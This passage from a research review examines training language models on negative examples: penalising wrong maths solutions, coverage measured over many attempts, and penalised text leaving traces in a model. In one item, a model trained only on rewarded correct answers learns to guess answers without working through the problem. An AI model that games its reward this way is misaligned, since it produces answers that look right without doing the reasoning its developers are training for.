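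Near misses, meaning plausible but wrong answers, worked best as negative examples. Hamdan and Yuret compared wrong options from the same question, wrong answers to other science questions, and unrelated text such as "is playing the piano". Wrong options from the same question gave the highest accuracy, but even unrelated text raised it to 70 per cent. Plain fine-tuning had made correct answers more likely without making the most plausible wrong ones much less likely. The negative adapter gave correct answers a lower likelihood than plausible wrong ones, even though it had never trained on correct answers.

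A few hundred wrong answers could hardly teach the model the science in the test, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that it already had the knowledge. The negative adapter may also have helped by learning how wrong options are typically worded. Subtracting its likelihood may also cancel a general preference for common phrases, which could explain why unrelated text helped.

The experiment measures how well the model chooses between supplied answers, not how well it writes its own. The two-adapter model cannot easily write text, so the 15-point gain does not show that it would produce more correct answers or a wider range of them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the idea of near misses to models that write their own solutions. It trains a separate model to produce wrong solutions with plausible reasoning and uses them as negatives.

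### Penalising wrong solutions in mathematics

In mathematics, a program can check any answer a model writes, so researchers can test free generation. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from its correct solutions and another only from its wrong ones. A version trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned from both. A weighted version applied the full penalty to wrong solutions but only a tenth of the usual reward to correct ones.

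They measured the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second figure measures coverage. A problem that a model solves in 2 per cent of attempts adds little to the first figure but has a 99.4 per cent chance of counting in the second.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 |
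|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Learning only from correct solutions improved single-attempt accuracy but reduced coverage on all three tests. Penalising only wrong solutions improved single-attempt accuracy by almost as much without reducing coverage. The AIME results are weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, so the rise from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent means two more problems solved.

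Every correct solution passes the check, so selection alone does not explain the loss of coverage. Chance may explain part of it. If the model uses a correct method 2 per cent of the time, that method is missing from about 85 per cent of batches of eight attempts, and training on the other methods then lowers its probability. The rare method sometimes gains probability instead, but over many rounds one method can come to dominate.

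In Zhu and colleagues' illustration, by contrast, penalising the wrong token "6" raises the probability of both "7" and "2", either of which could lead to a correct solution. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, so they do not keep narrowing the range of its answers to problems it can already solve.

A second test suggests that penalties mostly bring out ability the model already has. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without written reasoning, or "thinking". With thinking switched on, it solved 94.5 per cent of MATH problems in one attempt. With thinking switched off, training on wrong solutions raised its score to 94.0 per cent, while training on correct solutions alone did not improve it. However, penalties alone made performance worse when training continued for hundreds of updates, while the weighted version did not.

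### Results on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that the result depends on the starting model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, rewards alone or penalties alone helped, but using both worked better. Penalties alone only matched the combined method on problems solved within 32 attempts. On a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, either signal alone did harm.

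When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained only on correct solutions, it learned to guess answers without working through the problem. Training it only on wrong solutions, which were penalized, kept moving probability away from its most likely tokens until it produced garbled characters. The penalties removed wrong outputs without directing the model to right ones.

Tang and colleagues also varied the penalty on individual tokens. Penalising wrong tokens to which the model assigned high probability kept its predictions varied, while penalising unlikely ones made them less varied. This helps reconcile Zhu and colleagues' results with the squeezing effect, because negatives drawn from a model's own output often had a high probability, whereas negatives written by someone else may have a very low one.

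A wrong solution also contains many correct steps. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one model on 19,000 solutions with correct final answers and another on 19,000 with wrong ones, training both to imitate the text. The second model scored only 5 to 10 per cent lower than the first, and still much higher than Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on a set of competition problems. Penalising every token in a wrong solution can therefore penalise good reasoning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that this can make correct solutions less likely, and reduces the penalty on the tokens that cause the drop.

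All three of Tang and colleagues' models come from the Qwen family or build on it, but *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) also includes a Llama model. GRPO compares a model's attempts at the same problem with each other, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt is wrong. Using those failures as negative examples raised the share of MATH problems that the Llama model solved from 56.9 to 58.6 per cent in one attempt, and from 82.8 to 83.4 per cent within 16 attempts. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the same figures rose from 65.9 to 68.5 per cent and from 85.1 to 86.3 per cent. The gains are small and come from a single training run for each model and method.

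### Coverage after ordinary reinforcement learning

Standard reinforcement learning already combines rewards and penalties, but its effect on coverage varies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave models 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. After training on mathematics, a Qwen model solved 25 of the 30 problems at least once, up from 23, while a Gemma model fell from 20 to 18. On the AIME 2024 problems, the Qwen model fell from 27 to 25. Most of the Qwen model's changes depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024, so another set of attempts might have given different results.

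In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 51.2 to 48.3 per cent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 63.3 to 64.2 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model hit the length limit in 21.6 per cent of its attempts before training and 1.2 per cent afterwards, so shorter answers could have hidden a drop in the range of problems it could solve.

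A model can also solve as many problems as another while using fewer methods. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out that success within a given number of attempts depends only on how often a model is correct on each problem. Neither their GRPO model nor the model they compared it with was consistently better within 8 or 32 attempts, but the GRPO model's correct solutions had 15 per cent less varied wording.

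### Learning from penalised text

To penalise a text, developers have to show it to the model, which may then store information about it. In *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (2023), Fabien Roger tested this risk using Pythia-160M, a small language model, and random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26.

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
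2. Preference training then penalised 2,560 particular passwords after the same word, repeating each one 60 times.
3. Finally, the model learned to write 95 per cent of those passwords after the word "reverse". It continued to meet the other 5 per cent only as negatives.

After "reverse", the model gave the remaining passwords a 13 per cent higher likelihood than it would have with no memory of them. It had partly generalised from writing some penalised passwords to writing all of them. The effect appeared consistently in eight runs, but only in some models, and only when Roger froze half of the network and rewarded most of the penalised passwords in the last step.

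A random guess at one of these passwords would succeed about once in 4 × 10²² attempts, so a 13 per cent increase would almost never lead the model to write one. The experiment shows that penalised text can leave usable information in a model, but not that this happens to a harmful degree in ordinary training. Leaving a text out of the data avoids this particular risk.

### How far the gains support the theorem

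In theory, a generator that eventually receives a correct label for every string can achieve both validity and full coverage. An automatic checker in mathematics comes closer to this condition than most human feedback does, because it can label any answer the model writes. Human labels for toxicity cover only the failures that someone thought to collect.

Zhu and colleagues' results fit the theorem in one respect, since penalties raised accuracy without reducing coverage. But about a quarter of single attempts on MATH were still wrong after training, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts stayed at 96.9 per cent. The penalties preserved coverage the model already had, whereas the theorem is about a learner that acquires coverage from labelled examples.

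In the theorem, labels rule out candidate languages, whereas penalising a language model's outputs shifts probability towards others it already favours. If the model gives every correct solution almost no probability, penalising a few thousand wrong ones may only make it produce other wrong ones.

More positive examples can also restore lost coverage. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), the share of AMC23 problems that a model solved within 32 attempts fell from 87.5 to 76.7 per cent after training with a variant of GRPO, which already penalises wrong solutions. When the researchers stored verified correct solutions and trained on them again, the share reached 85.0 per cent.
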